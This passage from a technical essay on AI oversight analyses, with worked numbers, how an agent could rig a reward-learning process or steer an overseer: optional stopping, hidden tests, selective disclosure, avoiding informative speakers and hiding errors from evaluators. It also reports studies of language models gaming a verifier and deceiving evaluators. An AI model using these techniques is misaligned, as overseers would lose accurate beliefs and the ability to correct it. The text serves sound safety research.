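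These limits are exact only if evidence arrives in steps small enough that the overseer's belief lands on the threshold without jumping past it, which Brocas and Carrillo assume for convenience. The overseer does better with coarser evidence. If each test of a plan gives the right verdict 80% of the time, one favourable verdict raises her belief from 0.3 to 0.63, well beyond what the agent needs. The table gives our calculations for this and several other arrangements, as shares of all plans.

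| Evidence | Approved | Approved wrongly | Refused wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| The prosecutor's investigation | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Three 80% tests, all of them run | 34.2% | 7.3% | 3.1% |
| Up to three 80% tests, agent decides when to stop | 44.1% | 16.2% | 2.2% |
| Unlimited 80% tests, agent decides when to stop | 47.5% | 17.5% | 0% |
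| Unlimited 51% tests, agent decides when to stop | 59.0% | 29.0% | 0% |

With three tests available, letting the agent stop early more than doubles the number of wrong approvals. The agent stops if the first verdict is favourable, and otherwise runs the other two tests, which may outweigh the first. An overseer can prevent this by fixing the number of tests beforehand. Most of the harm from unlimited testing comes from weak tests, which let the agent steer the overseer's belief almost exactly to the threshold.

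In the worst form of this problem, which statisticians call reasoning to a foregone conclusion, an investigator is certain to reach a chosen result by collecting data until it appears. The bound rules this out for a Bayesian overseer who starts below the threshold, because $p/q$ is then below 1. An overseer who ran an ordinary significance test after each observation would have no such protection, because a test at the 5% level, repeated indefinitely as data accumulate, will eventually reject a true hypothesis. Bayesians also lose the protection if they start from an "improper" prior, whose total probability is infinite, because the derivation needs probabilities that sum to 1.

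### A middle option and a second source

Overseers often have an option between approving and refusing, such as a limited trial. Brocas and Carrillo include such an option, and it changes when the leader (here, the agent) stops gathering evidence. Suppose the overseer refuses when her belief is below 0.4, allows a trial from 0.4 and approves fully from 0.8. Her belief starts at 0.6, and full approval is worth 10 to the agent. The agent keeps testing while her belief is between 0.4 and 0.8, because it can stop and accept the trial at any time before her belief falls below 0.4.

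If the belief falls to 0.4, the agent can stop there and keep the trial, or continue with an even chance of reaching 0.8 before the case collapses. Continuing is worth 5, so the agent stops if the trial is worth more than 5 and continues otherwise. If the trial is worth 6, stopping at 0.4 or 0.8 gives the agent 8 on average, compared with 7.5 if it continued from 0.4. A valuable enough middle option therefore makes the agent stop gathering evidence once the belief has fallen.

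The overseer's best defence in this model is her own source of information. Brocas and Carrillo let the decision-maker pay to learn the truth after the leader stops. In one example that fits their formulas, her belief starts at one half, and she acts as the leader wishes once it reaches two thirds. The safe action is worth 1 to her and a correct bold one 1.5. If she can learn the truth for 0.15, the leader has to raise her belief to 0.9 before she will act without checking. His chance of success drops from 75% to 56%, and the share of bad cases in which he gets his way drops from one half to one ninth. She never pays to check, because he always gives her enough evidence that checking isn't worthwhile. According to a USC news release on the published article, competition between sources also weakens the leader's influence and can remove it entirely.

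### Tests the overseer does not see

The prosecutor's 60% assumes that he reports the result whatever it is and that the judge knows how he chose the investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is a fair approximation where the law requires disclosure, as American law does for evidence that favours the accused, or where researchers must register a trial before enrolling anyone. They also show that the prosecutor could do no better by communicating with the same rational judge in any other way. Their model gives both parties the same prior, an assumption Alonso and Câmara drop in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. The original model also needs a definite list of possible states. One objection in the discussion around *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist's forum post that applies the model to persuasive AI, is that nobody could write down such a list in most practical cases.

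An overseer who doesn't know how the agent chose the evidence can do worse than the judge. For example, the agent might privately run up to three of the 80% tests and show her only the first favourable verdict, while she assumes it ran no other tests. A right plan gets at least one favourable verdict 99.2% of the time and a wrong one 48.8% of the time, so she approves 63.9% of plans. If she understood the evidence, she would approve at most 60%. She gives each approved plan a 0.63 probability of being right, but the true probability is 0.47.

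This time the agent does move the average. If the overseer stays at 0.3 when she sees nothing, her final belief averages 0.51. A learning process that copied her beliefs would be riggable, and an auditor who compared average final beliefs with the prior would notice the shift.

A more suspicious overseer suspects that there may be hidden tests. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies this case. A sender publicly commits to one experiment and reports it honestly, but may then run more experiments in private and disclose only some of the results. The receiver doesn't know how many the sender can run. The worry is realistic, since Dai and colleagues cite a count of 4,209 clinical trials legally required to report results within a year, of which only 40.9% did so.

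In their main example, the receiver picks an action of 0, 2 or 3, and the sender's payoff equals the action. We can read the three actions as refusal, a trial and full approval. The receiver moves from 0 to 2 at a belief of one third and from 2 to 3 at two thirds. If the prior is 0.2, the sender's best public experiment leaves the belief at one third with probability 0.6 and at zero otherwise, for an average payoff of 1.2.

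Now suppose that half of all senders can run one extra experiment. When the belief is one third, such a sender will run a decisive test in private and reveal the result only if it is good, hoping to turn a trial into full approval. The receiver expects this, so by Bayes's rule silence lowers her belief from one third to one fifth, and she refuses. She also refuses senders who could not run the extra experiment, because she cannot tell them apart from those hiding a bad result. Dai and colleagues prove that in this example the sender gets less than 1.2 in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither side would want to depart.

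The result depends on whether the sender could still gain from good news after the public experiment. Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if no such gain is possible. Both beliefs that the prosecutor induces in the judge are credible, because at one half she already convicts and at zero no evidence can change her mind. The prosecutor can therefore still obtain his 60% conviction rate in some equilibrium, however uncertain the judge is about his private inquiries. Suspicion of hidden tests helps an overseer least in the simplest case, where she only approves or refuses.

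Knowing exactly how many extra experiments are possible doesn't help the receiver either. A sender who can run three more will run three meaningless ones and publish them, which proves that nothing remains hidden. If the number has no upper limit, in one equilibrium the receiver assumes the worst about anything left open, so the sender reveals everything. But there can also be an equilibrium in which the sender gets nearly the full payoff from persuasion, and the theory doesn't determine which one people will settle into.

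### Language models as persuaders

Several groups have tested whether language models can play these roles. *Information Bargaining* used 87 persuasion settings and screened five models on the 62 that have known theoretical solutions. Only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, came close enough to those solutions to be used in the main experiments.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had models argue for 475 claims from debate sites and similar collections. The receiver was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which stated its position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). DeepSeek-R1 moved the receiver's position by an average of 0.23 points with a single message and 1.27 points over three rounds, in which the persuader could adapt to the replies. The corresponding shifts were 0.14 and 1.04 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet,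 and 0.06 and 0.62 for GPT-4o. These persuaders date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how persuasive current models are.

Reinforcement learning against the same receiver raised a three-billion-parameter model from 0.21 to 0.38 over three rounds, and the trained model also did better against two receivers not used in training. Receivers differed greatly in how far a message moved them. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama.

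Shifts like these are hard to explain as changes in spread alone. If a receiver's position rose in proportion to its belief, and the receiver allowed for the persuader always arguing in favour, the average shift should be close to zero unless the receiver had underrated the claims to begin with. An average gain of more than a point suggests that the small models took one-sided arguments at face value, like the overseer who didn't suspect hidden tests.

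He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, tried to supply the missing commitment in conversation. Their persuader describes how honest it is likely to be. A car seller, for instance, might tell the buyer to assume an 80% chance that the seller will lie if the car is bad. The buyer can then work out how much to trust a favourable report, and in one version the persuader spells out the calculation. Across 100 scenarios, GPT-5 won acceptance in 98% of cases with this version, against 63% with a simple appeal and 61% with stronger rhetoric. In a run of 1,000 scenarios, with DeepSeek-V3.1 persuading models that knew the theory, the rates were 98% with the calculation and 21% with the simple appeal.

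He and colleagues then tested whether the reasoning itself made the messages persuasive. With correct calculations, the persuader succeeded in 80% of cases against receivers that knew the theory. With wrong calculations it succeeded in 56%, so the receivers did notice errors. But with irrelevant calculations it still succeeded in 75%. He and colleagues conclude that the authority of numbers accounts for more of the effect than correct Bayesian reasoning does. In a blind comparison, 25 AI researchers preferred the Bayesian messages 63% of the time.

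In another check, He and colleagues tripled the penalty for accepting a bad offer. A rational receiver should then need more confidence that the offer is good before accepting it, which lowers the ceiling $p/q$. Acceptance fell from 96% to 31% for the version that showed its calculations, as the theory predicts, but only from 58% to 50% for a version that made the same argument in everyday language. An overseer who relies on higher stakes to make a model more careful might get less protection when the persuader avoids numbers.

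Nothing in these conversations holds the persuader to its description of itself. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), which has language models play the prosecutor and the judge, also departs from the original model. Its prosecutor selects from existing evidence because a real investigation is hard to simulate in words.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, come closest to testing the choice of when to stop showing evidence. They divided trial records from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, into separate pieces of evidence and showed them over three rounds to language models acting as judges. Every judge eventually saw the same evidence, but some saw the most incriminating pieces first and others saw them last. After the first round, GPT-5 convicted 87.0% of defendants when the most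 incriminating pieces came first and 21.9% when they came last, although it was instructed to update as a Bayesian would. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 87.0% and 44.7%.

Much of this gap is reasonable, because after one round the judges have seen different evidence. The gap measures what a prosecutor could gain by choosing the order of evidence and ending the trial after that round. With Bayesian judges, the gap would close by the third round, but Cheng and colleagues found that all the models gave too much weight to what came first. Letting a trial run its full length would therefore undo only part of the prosecutor's advantage. To put the strongest evidence first, the prosecutor must also have seen all of it beforehand, which the leader in Brocas and Carrillo's model has not.

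## Mixed statements of fact and value, and agents that know more than the learner

A prosecutor who has read all the evidence before a trial can predict how the judge will respond to each piece, although the judge cannot. An agent may have the same advantage over the process that learns its reward. Designers who test that process for conservation have to compute the expected probabilities from somebody's beliefs, which may leave out things the agent knows. The test also covers each reward function separately, so it can miss evidence that ties a reward function to a fact about the world.

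### The hard task

Armstrong gave an example of such evidence in 2014, in a third version of the cake-or-death puzzle that he called "ultra-sophisticated". An agent assigns equal probability to two reward functions, one that gives 1 for a cake and one that gives 1 for a death. It gets one attempt to produce either a cake or a death. One of these tasks is easy and the other is hard. The agent would always succeed at the easy task and would succeed at the hard one 10% of the time, but it doesn't know which is which, so it considers four worlds equally likely.

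| World | Right task | Chance of success with cake | Chance of success with death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cake | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | cake | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | death | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | death | 0.1 | 1 |

Whichever task the agent attempts, it succeeds with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55. A success is worth ½ to it, so the nominal value is 0.275.

The agent then overhears someone it trusts say that "the true morality is the hard task". This rules out worlds 1 and 4. Cake is right in world 2 and death in world 3, so each reward function still has probability one half, but the right task is now certain to be the hard one. An attempt at cake earns reward only if cake is right, and then succeeds 10% of the time, so its nominal value falls to ½ × 0.1 = 0.05.

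Armstrong concluded that the agent would much rather have manipulated or murdered the speaker, or avoided the conversation. Conserving each reward function's probability doesn't prevent this, because both probabilities are one half whether or not the agent listens.

The loss comes entirely from the covariance term. If the agent attempts a cake after hearing the sentence and succeeds, this is evidence that cake was the easy task and therefore the wrong one, so the probability of the cake function drops to 1/11. If the attempt fails, that probability rises to 1. The average is 0.55 × 1/11 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.5, as before. But the agent now gives the cake function a high probability only when it has no cake, and the covariance is 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.55 = −0.225.

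### Whether the agent would refuse to listen

A reader objected that conservation of expected evidence still applies to the agent's expected utility, so the agent can't expect to lose by listening. This is correct if the agent doesn't know what the speaker will say. The opposite sentence, "the true morality is the easy task", would leave worlds 1 and 4 and raise the nominal value to 0.5. The two sentences are equally likely, so the expected nominal value is the average of 0.05 and 0.5, which is 0.275.

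Listening even has a small positive value if the agent will also find out which task is hard. The middle column below is for an agent that doesn't find out, and the last column is for one that does.

| What the agent hears | Nominal value, difficulty unknown | Nominal value, difficulty known |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.275 | 0.5 |
| "The hard task" | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| "The easy task" | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average of the two sentences | 0.275 | 0.55 |

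Armstrong replied that conservation holds for such mixed statements only if the designers explicitly build it in. He compared the agent to a child for whom taking a cookie becomes wrong only when his mother says so. The child knows she would say it is wrong, so he takes the cookie without asking. Armstrong agreed that this is a stupid way to reason, but a badly designed update rule can work the same way. Another reader thought that a confident prediction of "bad" should already count as evidence that an act is bad.

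The example therefore depends on what the agent can foresee and on how the learning process updates. Suppose the agent has seen the speaker's notes and knows that the sentence will be "the hard task". A coherent Bayesian would already believe the sentence, and would expect 0.05 whether or not it listened. But if the learning process counts the sentence only once the agent has heard it, the nominal value is 0.275 without listening and 0.05 with it. The agent would give up as much as 0.225 to avoid hearing the sentence.

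The designers lose most when this agent also knows which task is easy. If it doesn't listen, it does the easy task, which gives a nominal value of 0.5 and an intended value of 0. If it listens, it attempts the hard task, and both values are 0.1.

This process is unriggable but influenceable. If the agent attempts a cake and fails, it knows that cake is the hard task. The cake reward function then has probability 1 if the agent listened and 1/2 if it did not, so no table assigning reward functions to environments can reproduce the process.

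An incoherent update rule can also give the agent a motive to avoid or seek out a speaker, without any foresight. If the rule accepts "the hard task" but ignores "the easy task" as too convenient to be true, listening is worth (0.05 + 0.275)/2 ≈ 0.16 on average, so the agent avoids the speaker. Under the reverse rule, listening is worth about 0.39, so the agent seeks the speaker out. The expected probability of each reward function is one half in every case.

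An agent that mixes facts with values has the same motive as one that pressures its programmer to change the values directly, so one reader thought the mixture only added confusion. The mixture matters because it passes the test. In the cookie example, the child expects that asking would raise the probability that taking the cookie is wrong, which ordinary conservation forbids. The sentence about the hard task changes neither of the probabilities that the test covers.

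### Conserving facts and rewards together

Armstrong proposed extending the condition to mixed statements, which use "and", "or" and "not" to combine claims of the form "this reward function is correct" with facts that don't depend on which of two actions the agent chooses. The expected probability of every mixed statement must be the same after either action. The original condition is the special case in which the statement is just "this reward function is correct".

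The overheard sentence translates as "either cake is hard and the cake function is correct, or death is hard and the death function is correct". An agent that foresees the sentence expects this statement to have probability 1 if it listens and 1/2 if it doesn't, so the process fails the extended test. To pass, the process has to give the statement probability 1 as soon as the agent can foresee it, and then the agent gains nothing by staying away.

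By our calculations, the extended condition also rules out some of the earlier examples. One is the child with four equally likely environments. If the child asks the mother, the statement "the mother would say 'banker', the father would say 'doctor', and the banker function is correct" has an expected probability of ¼, because she says "banker" half the time and the statement then has probability one half. If the child asks the father, the expected probability is zero, because he says either "banker", which contradicts the second part, or "doctor", which contradicts the third.

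The household robot that could ask either an adult or an infant fails as well, because the expected probability of the statement "the adult wants cooking, and cooking is the task" is ½ if the robot asks the adult and ¼ if it asks the infant.

To use the extended test, the designers would also have to specify the joint probability that a reward function is correct and a certain fact is true, because the rule $P(R \mid h)$ gives only the probability of each reward function. Armstrong felt that his new condition was sufficient for proper learning, but added that he had felt the same about the original one and that his intuition was probably unreliable here.

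### The parents' diaries

Even with a complete list of statements, we still have to choose whose expectations the test should use. We call the part of the system that computes $P(R \mid h)$ the learner, to separate its assumptions from the knowledge the agent uses to plan. In the one-step example of the child and its parents, suppose the learner assumes that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". The agent has read the parents' diaries and knows that the mother will say "banker" with probability 0.9 and the father with probability 0.3.

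Asking either parent is worth 5.5 under the learner's odds, and the process is unriggable. Under the agent's odds, asking the mother is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 and asking the father is worth 3.7. So the agent asks the mother, and the banker function's expected probability is 0.9 instead of 0.3.

In Armstrong and colleagues' formula for nominal value, the agent predicts the results of its actions with the same prior that determines whether the process is unriggable. If the agent plans with better information than the designers used in the test, it is no longer guaranteed to avoid actions that are certain to sacrifice reward. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 2 under both functions. Asking the father is then certain to be better under either function, but the agent still asks the mother, because it calculates a value of 7.1 for asking her and 3.7 for asking him.

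The learner's odds can be well calibrated and still give no protection against manipulation. Suppose that, across many families, the mother's chance of saying "banker" is 0.9 in half of them and 0.1 in the other half, while the father's is 0.7 in half and 0.3 in half, independently of hers. Each parent says "banker" half the time overall, exactly as the learner assumes. An agent that has read the diaries asks whichever parent is more likely to say "banker" in each family, and hears that answer in (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3)/4 = 70% of cases. An auditor could catch this by averaging the learner's final beliefs over many families.

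Two of the gridworld experiments by Armstrong and colleagues show the extreme case, in which the agent knows both parents' answers for certain but the learner stays evenly split between the banker and doctor reward functions until the agent hears one. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent asked neither and went straight for the money. It counted this as 4.9, although the correct reward was −0.1 and going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother to hear the answer it already knew, then went back for the money. It received 9.5, but going directly to the money would have earned 9.9 under the banker function.

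### The ghost

Armstrong argued in 2021 that unriggable but influenceable processes are generally unstable, because new information tends to make them riggable. The child's process is unriggable only while the two ways its parents could disagree are equally likely, and almost anything the agent learns about one parent will upset this balance. The process stays unriggable only if the agent cannot get such information or the information happens to preserve the balance.

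Even a slight imbalance can change what the agent does. In the gridworld, visiting the father instead of the mother saves two steps in total, which is worth 0.2, while hearing "banker" instead of "doctor" is worth 9. So the agent will visit the mother if her chance of saying "banker" is more than 0.2/9, or about 2.2 percentage points, higher than the father's. The chess agent that could swap its reward functions is just as sensitive to a hint about the coin.

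Armstrong contrasted the two independent parents with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career. Once the child has chosen a parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. This leaves two environments, one where the ghost favours banking and one where it favours medicine. If these are equally likely, each possible history has the same probability as it had with four equally likely environments, so nobody could tell from a record of questions and answers whether the parents were independent or possessed.

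Finding the mother's diary changes only what the agent expects from the mother, whereas finding the ghost's diary changes what it expects from both parents equally. If the ghost turns out to favour banking with probability 0.9, asking either parent is worth 9.1. An ordinary earlier agreement between the parents would have the same effect as the ghost.

The ghost makes the choice of parent harmless, but the agent may also be able to skip asking. Suppose it learns from the ghost's diary that the ghost favours medicine with probability 0.9, while the learner hasn't seen the diary and remains evenly split. In the gridworld, asking the father is now worth 0.1 × 9.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.6, while going straight for the money still has a nominal value of 4.9, so the agent doesn't ask. If the designers want the child to follow the ghost's opinion, the intended value of going straight for the money is only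 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 = 0.9. Armstrong's stability argument therefore applies when the learner receives the new information along with the agent. If only the agent receives it, a process that is uninfluenceable under the learner's prior can still be riggable under the agent's.

### When the two start from different beliefs

Economists have studied the same gap between people who openly disagree. Alonso and Câmara point out that without the courtroom model's shared prior, a sender's expectation of the receiver's later belief can differ from the receiver's present belief. They add that their model also fits a receiver who doesn't realise that the sender has private information, because the sender then chooses tests as if the two openly disagreed. An agent that has read a diary is in the same position as this sender if the learner doesn't know the agent has read it.

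The direction of the expected change is predictable in simple cases. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) proved in *Information Validates the Prior* that, under certain ordering conditions, each person expects a more informative experiment to bring the other's average estimate closer to their own prior. For example, suppose the learner gives banking a probability of 0.5 and the agent gives it 0.9. A test that is right 80% of the time will move the learner to 0.8 or 0.2. The agent expects the favourable result with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so it expects the learner to end at 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 ≈ 0.64 on average. If the test were always right, the agent would expect the learner to end at 0.9 on average.

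An agent that prefers banking will therefore run honest tests when it privately believes that banking is right, and avoid them when it believes the opposite. When there are only two possibilities, its tests can, on average, move the learner only toward what the agent believes.

With three or more possibilities, an agent can use honest tests to move the learner further from what the agent believes. In an example from Alonso and Câmara, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects from it. The benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and expects 1.1. The bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, and expects 1.7. The politician thinks the bureaucrat is far too optimistic, and she expects that a test revealing the exact benefit would lower his effort to 1.1 on average.

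Her best choice is a test that determines only whether the benefit is 1.5. The bureaucrat's effort drops to 1.5 if it is and rises to 1.83 if it isn't. He thinks the second result is 60% likely, so he expects his effort to average 1.7, as conservation requires. She thinks it is 90% likely, so she expects an average of 1.8. After that result, she is 94% sure that the benefit is the lowest of the three possible values, while he is 83% sure that it is the highest.

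Alonso and Câmara show that such opportunities are the rule. If there are at least three possible states, the receiver acts on an expected value and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with the action, the sender can gain from some test for almost every pair of priors. Disagreement does not, however, enlarge the set of beliefs that the sender can produce in the receiver. Writing $p^S$ and $p^R$ for the priors of sender and receiver, and $q^S$ and $q^R$ for their beliefs after the same result, they prove that

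$$q^R_\theta = \frac{q^S_\theta \, p^R_\theta / p^S_\theta}{\sum_{\theta'} q^S_{\theta'} \, p^R_{\theta'} / p^S_{\theta'}}$$

for each state $\theta$. This means that a sender who knows both priors can work out the receiver's reaction from her own. She gains because she assigns different odds to the results.

In real oversight, each side may know something the other does not. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a person who privately knows the reward and an AI that privately knows how good its proposals are. The AI decides whether to defer, and the person decides whether to override it. The model leaves out physical effects that carry over between rounds, but the players' choices still affect the belief they share in later rounds.

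### Evidence picked by someone who has seen it

An agent that has already seen the evidence can also choose which part of it the learner receives. Suppose banking and medicine are equally likely to suit the child, and each parent independently names the right career 80% of the time. The agent hears both answers but reports only one, and it reports "banker" if either parent said it. The learner believes that the agent asked one parent at random, so it assigns banking a probability of 0.8 after hearing "banker" and 0.2 after hearing "doctor".

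The learner hears "banker" in 96% of cases if banking is right and in 36% if it is wrong, or 66% overall. As with the overseer who saw only favourable tests, its average belief rises, from 0.5 to 0.66 × 0.8 + 0.34 × 0.2 ≈ 0.60. If the learner understood the selection, its belief would rise to only 0.73 after "banker" and fall to 0.06 after "doctor", so its average belief would stay at 0.5.

The learner's suspicion restores conservation only when it is accurate. If the learner assumes this kind of selection but the agent actually reports a parent at random, the learner's belief in banking averages about 0.39, so an agent that preferred medicine could exploit the mistake by reporting honestly.

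*The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (Oikonomou and Raonic, 2026) shows how large the effect of selection can be, using agents that search for the equations governing simulated physical systems. A fixed program, the verifier, decides whether the right equation is among 92 combinations of candidate terms. The verifier receives only a numerical summary of the data, which the agent picks from twelve permitted summaries. Coarse summaries contain numerical errors that the verifier can misclassify as missing physics. The agent's score rewards a definite verdict and can be higher for a rejection based on a large mismatch than for a correct identification.

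When the agent always chose the summary with the highest score, the verifier wrongly rejected the candidates in all 1,500 cases where they included the right equation. The agent had only chosen a summary after seeing the verdict each would produce, and had not changed the data, the verifier or its thresholds.

Oikonomou and Raonic also gave the choice to three of Anthropic's Claude models. When the models were told to be accurate, their choices led to between 2 and 7 wrong verdicts in 180 cases. This rose to between 102 and 174 when they were told to maximise the score, and to 179 or 180 when they were told to report missing physics. The models could often recognise the problem. In separate prompts, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked one particular summary as the least trustworthy in 188 of 216 cases, but it chose that summary in 175 of those 188 when its goal was to report missing physics.

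One safeguard accepted a verdict only if four prescribed summaries agreed. It gave 3 wrong verdicts in 1,800 cases but left 362 unanswered. Always using the same fine-grained summary gave 41 wrong verdicts and left 317 cases unanswered. On a second benchmark, the fixed summary was right in all 900 cases, while the agreement rule left 255 unanswered. Fixing the summary in advance removes the agent's choice. Requiring agreement protects less reliably, because an agent that could construct its own summaries might find several that agree on the wrong verdict. Oikonomou and Raonic did not test such an agent.

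Selected evidence can also mislead language models. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found that models often accept claims that a selection of true statements suggests but doesn't establish. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of such claims, and acceptance stayed above 50% after a majority vote among several agents. Checking that each statement is true would not have prevented this. They also found that valid evidence could produce similar patterns of response, so measuring how strongly an item moves a model's beliefs is not enough to identify manipulation. A monitor that checked whether any item directly supported the claim improved the accuracy of the models' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

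### Feedback from people who see only part of the behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models, raises the same problem when the person giving feedback sees only part of what the model did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their main example, an agent installs software and can keep error messages out of the log that the evaluator reads. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

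In our own example, a successful installation has a reward of 10, a visible failure −10, a hidden failure −12 and no attempt 0. Half of all attempts succeed, and every success appears in the log. An agent that hides its errors has a true expected reward of ½ × 10 − ½ × 12 = −1, compared with 0 for one that shows them. Suppose the evaluator thinks an empty log means a hidden failure with probability 0.25 and no attempt otherwise. She then values an empty log at −3 and estimates the expected reward of the agent that hides its errors as ½ × 10 − ½ × 3 = 3.5. Training on her feedback favours hiding errors whenever the probability she assigns to a hidden failure is below 5/6.

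Lang and colleagues proved that a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't must differ from a truly optimal policy in at least one of two ways. It makes the evaluator overestimate it more, which they call deceptive inflation, or it gives up reward to stop her underestimating it, which they call overjustification. They compare overjustification to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

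Lang and colleagues also identified a case in which the problem disappears. If the evaluator knows the agent's policy and updates correctly, the average reward she infers equals the true average. In our example, she would know that an empty log always means a hidden failure, value it at −12, and arrive at the true average of −1. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. Without them, the problem arises because the evaluator interprets the log using a fixed assumption about how the agent behaves, while training changes that behaviour.

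One fix is for the learner to model what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated settings. It led to the best policy in three, though in one of those by luck, while ordinary training did so in none.

Lang and Forré (2025) developed the idea further in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They start from an earlier experiment in which evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and thought it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A learner that knew about this mistake could take the approval as evidence that people want the hand to grasp the ball, not hover in front of it. To avoid specifying a belief about every detail of the behaviour, Lang and Forré describe the evaluator's belief as a list of features and how strongly she thinks each is present.

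Some ambiguity can remain if an evaluator always believes two features are present to the same degree, because the learner can then infer from her feedback only the sum of the values she gives them, not each value. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about the available observations are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. They also show that the learner can use a broader model in place of her exact beliefs if the model can represent everything compatible with those beliefs and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from existing AI models, but their work is theoretical and they don't test this.

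Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, argue that belief models specified by hand do not carry over to open-ended tasks in ordinary language. They instead train a second model, the monitor, to expose deception using a record of everything the agent did. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's claims and penalises the agent for those it confirms. This works only if the penalty outweighs what the agent gains from the evaluator's mistakes. In the software example, hiding errors raises the apparent reward by 3.5, so the expected penalty would have to exceed 3.5.

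In tests with language models of four and eight billion parameters, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative. It also raised the rate of success without deception by 15.3% on a search task and 39.8% on a shopping task. The improvement persisted when the monitor was weaker than the agent.

A monitor of this kind can expose an agent's hidden actions, but hidden knowledge is harder to detect. The monitor can see the child read the diaries during the episode. But if the child already knew its parents' opinions from earlier training, the monitor sees only that it asked its mother and followed her advice.

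## Making the reward depend only on facts outside the agent's control

Designers can change the learning process so that the learned reward depends only on facts the agent cannot alter, rather than leave the process as it is and monitor for an agent that exploits it. Armstrong and colleagues prove a theorem that might seem to make this change unnecessary when the process is already unriggable. They also give two ways to repair a riggable process.

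### An equivalent process that learns facts

By Theorem 4 of their paper, for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable process, possibly over a larger set of environments, that gives every observation the same probability and has the same expected mixture of reward functions, $e(h_n)$, after every complete history. The nominal value of a policy depends on the learning process only through this mixture, so the two processes give every policy the same nominal value and have the same optimal policies.

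The proof builds the second process from deterministic environments, each of which fixes what the agent would observe after every possible sequence of actions. Let $\tau(hao) = e(hao) - e(h)$ be the change in the expected mixture when the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and observes $o$. The construction gives environment $\mu$ the reward function

$$R_\mu = e(h_0) + \sum_{\mathbf a} \tau(h_{\mu,\mathbf a}),$$

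where $h_0$ is the empty history, the sum runs over all action sequences $\mathbf a$ of every length, and $h_{\mu,\mathbf a}$ is the history that $\mu$ would produce in response to $\mathbf a$.

The sum includes changes that would have followed actions the agent never took. These changes average to zero, because the construction makes the responses to different actions independent and unriggability makes the expected change after any action zero. The changes along the path the agent took add up to $e(h_n) - e(h_0)$, so the agent ends with the mixture it would have had under the original process.

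In the example of the child with four equally likely environments, the starting mixture is $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$. Hearing "banker" from either parent adds $\tfrac12(R_B - R_D)$, and hearing "doctor" subtracts the same amount. If both parents would say "banker", the construction adds this twice, and the reward function is $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$. If both would say "doctor", it is $\tfrac32 R_D - \tfrac12 R_B$. If they disagree, the two changes cancel and the reward function is the starting mixture.

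With rewards of 10 for the banker function and 1 for the doctor function, the equivalent reward functions are worth 14.5 when both parents would say "banker", −3.5 when both would say "doctor" and 5.5 when they would disagree. A child who hears "banker" from its mother doesn't know what its father would have said, so it averages 14.5 and 5.5 and gets 10, as before. But in the environment where both parents favour banking, the equivalent reward function penalises success in medicine.

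Armstrong and colleagues give another solution, which assigns $2R_B$ when both say "banker", $2R_D$ when both say "doctor", and zero reward when they disagree. Any reward function $X$ works for the two rows where they disagree, provided the rows where they agree are $2R_B - X$ and $2R_D - X$. No choice of $X$ makes every row an ordinary mixture of the two careers. If $X$ gives banking a weight of $x$ and medicine $1-x$, then $2R_B - X$ gives medicine a weight of $x-1$ and $2R_D - X$ gives banking a weight of $-x$. At least one of these weights is always negative.

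Sometimes the four original environments are not enough. In a variant, the parents write down their answers, the child picks one parent, and then sees both notes, although only the chosen parent's answer counts. The child now knows which of the four environments it is in, so the environment "mother says banker, father says doctor" would need the reward function $R_B$ if the child picked the mother and $R_D$ if it picked the father. The theorem still holds, but the construction has to add twelve impossible environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. All sixteen environments are equally likely. A child that picks the father and sees "banker" on both notes could be in any of four environments, whose reward functions average to $R_B$.

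### The chess game under the same construction

Armstrong and colleagues do not apply the construction to their chess example, so this derivation is ours. The agent either leaves its reward functions alone or swaps them, and then sees how the coin lands. A deterministic environment fixes how the coin would land in each case, so there are four possible environments, each with probability ¼.

| Coin if left alone / if swapped | Equivalent reward function | If white wins | If black wins |
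|---|---|---|---|
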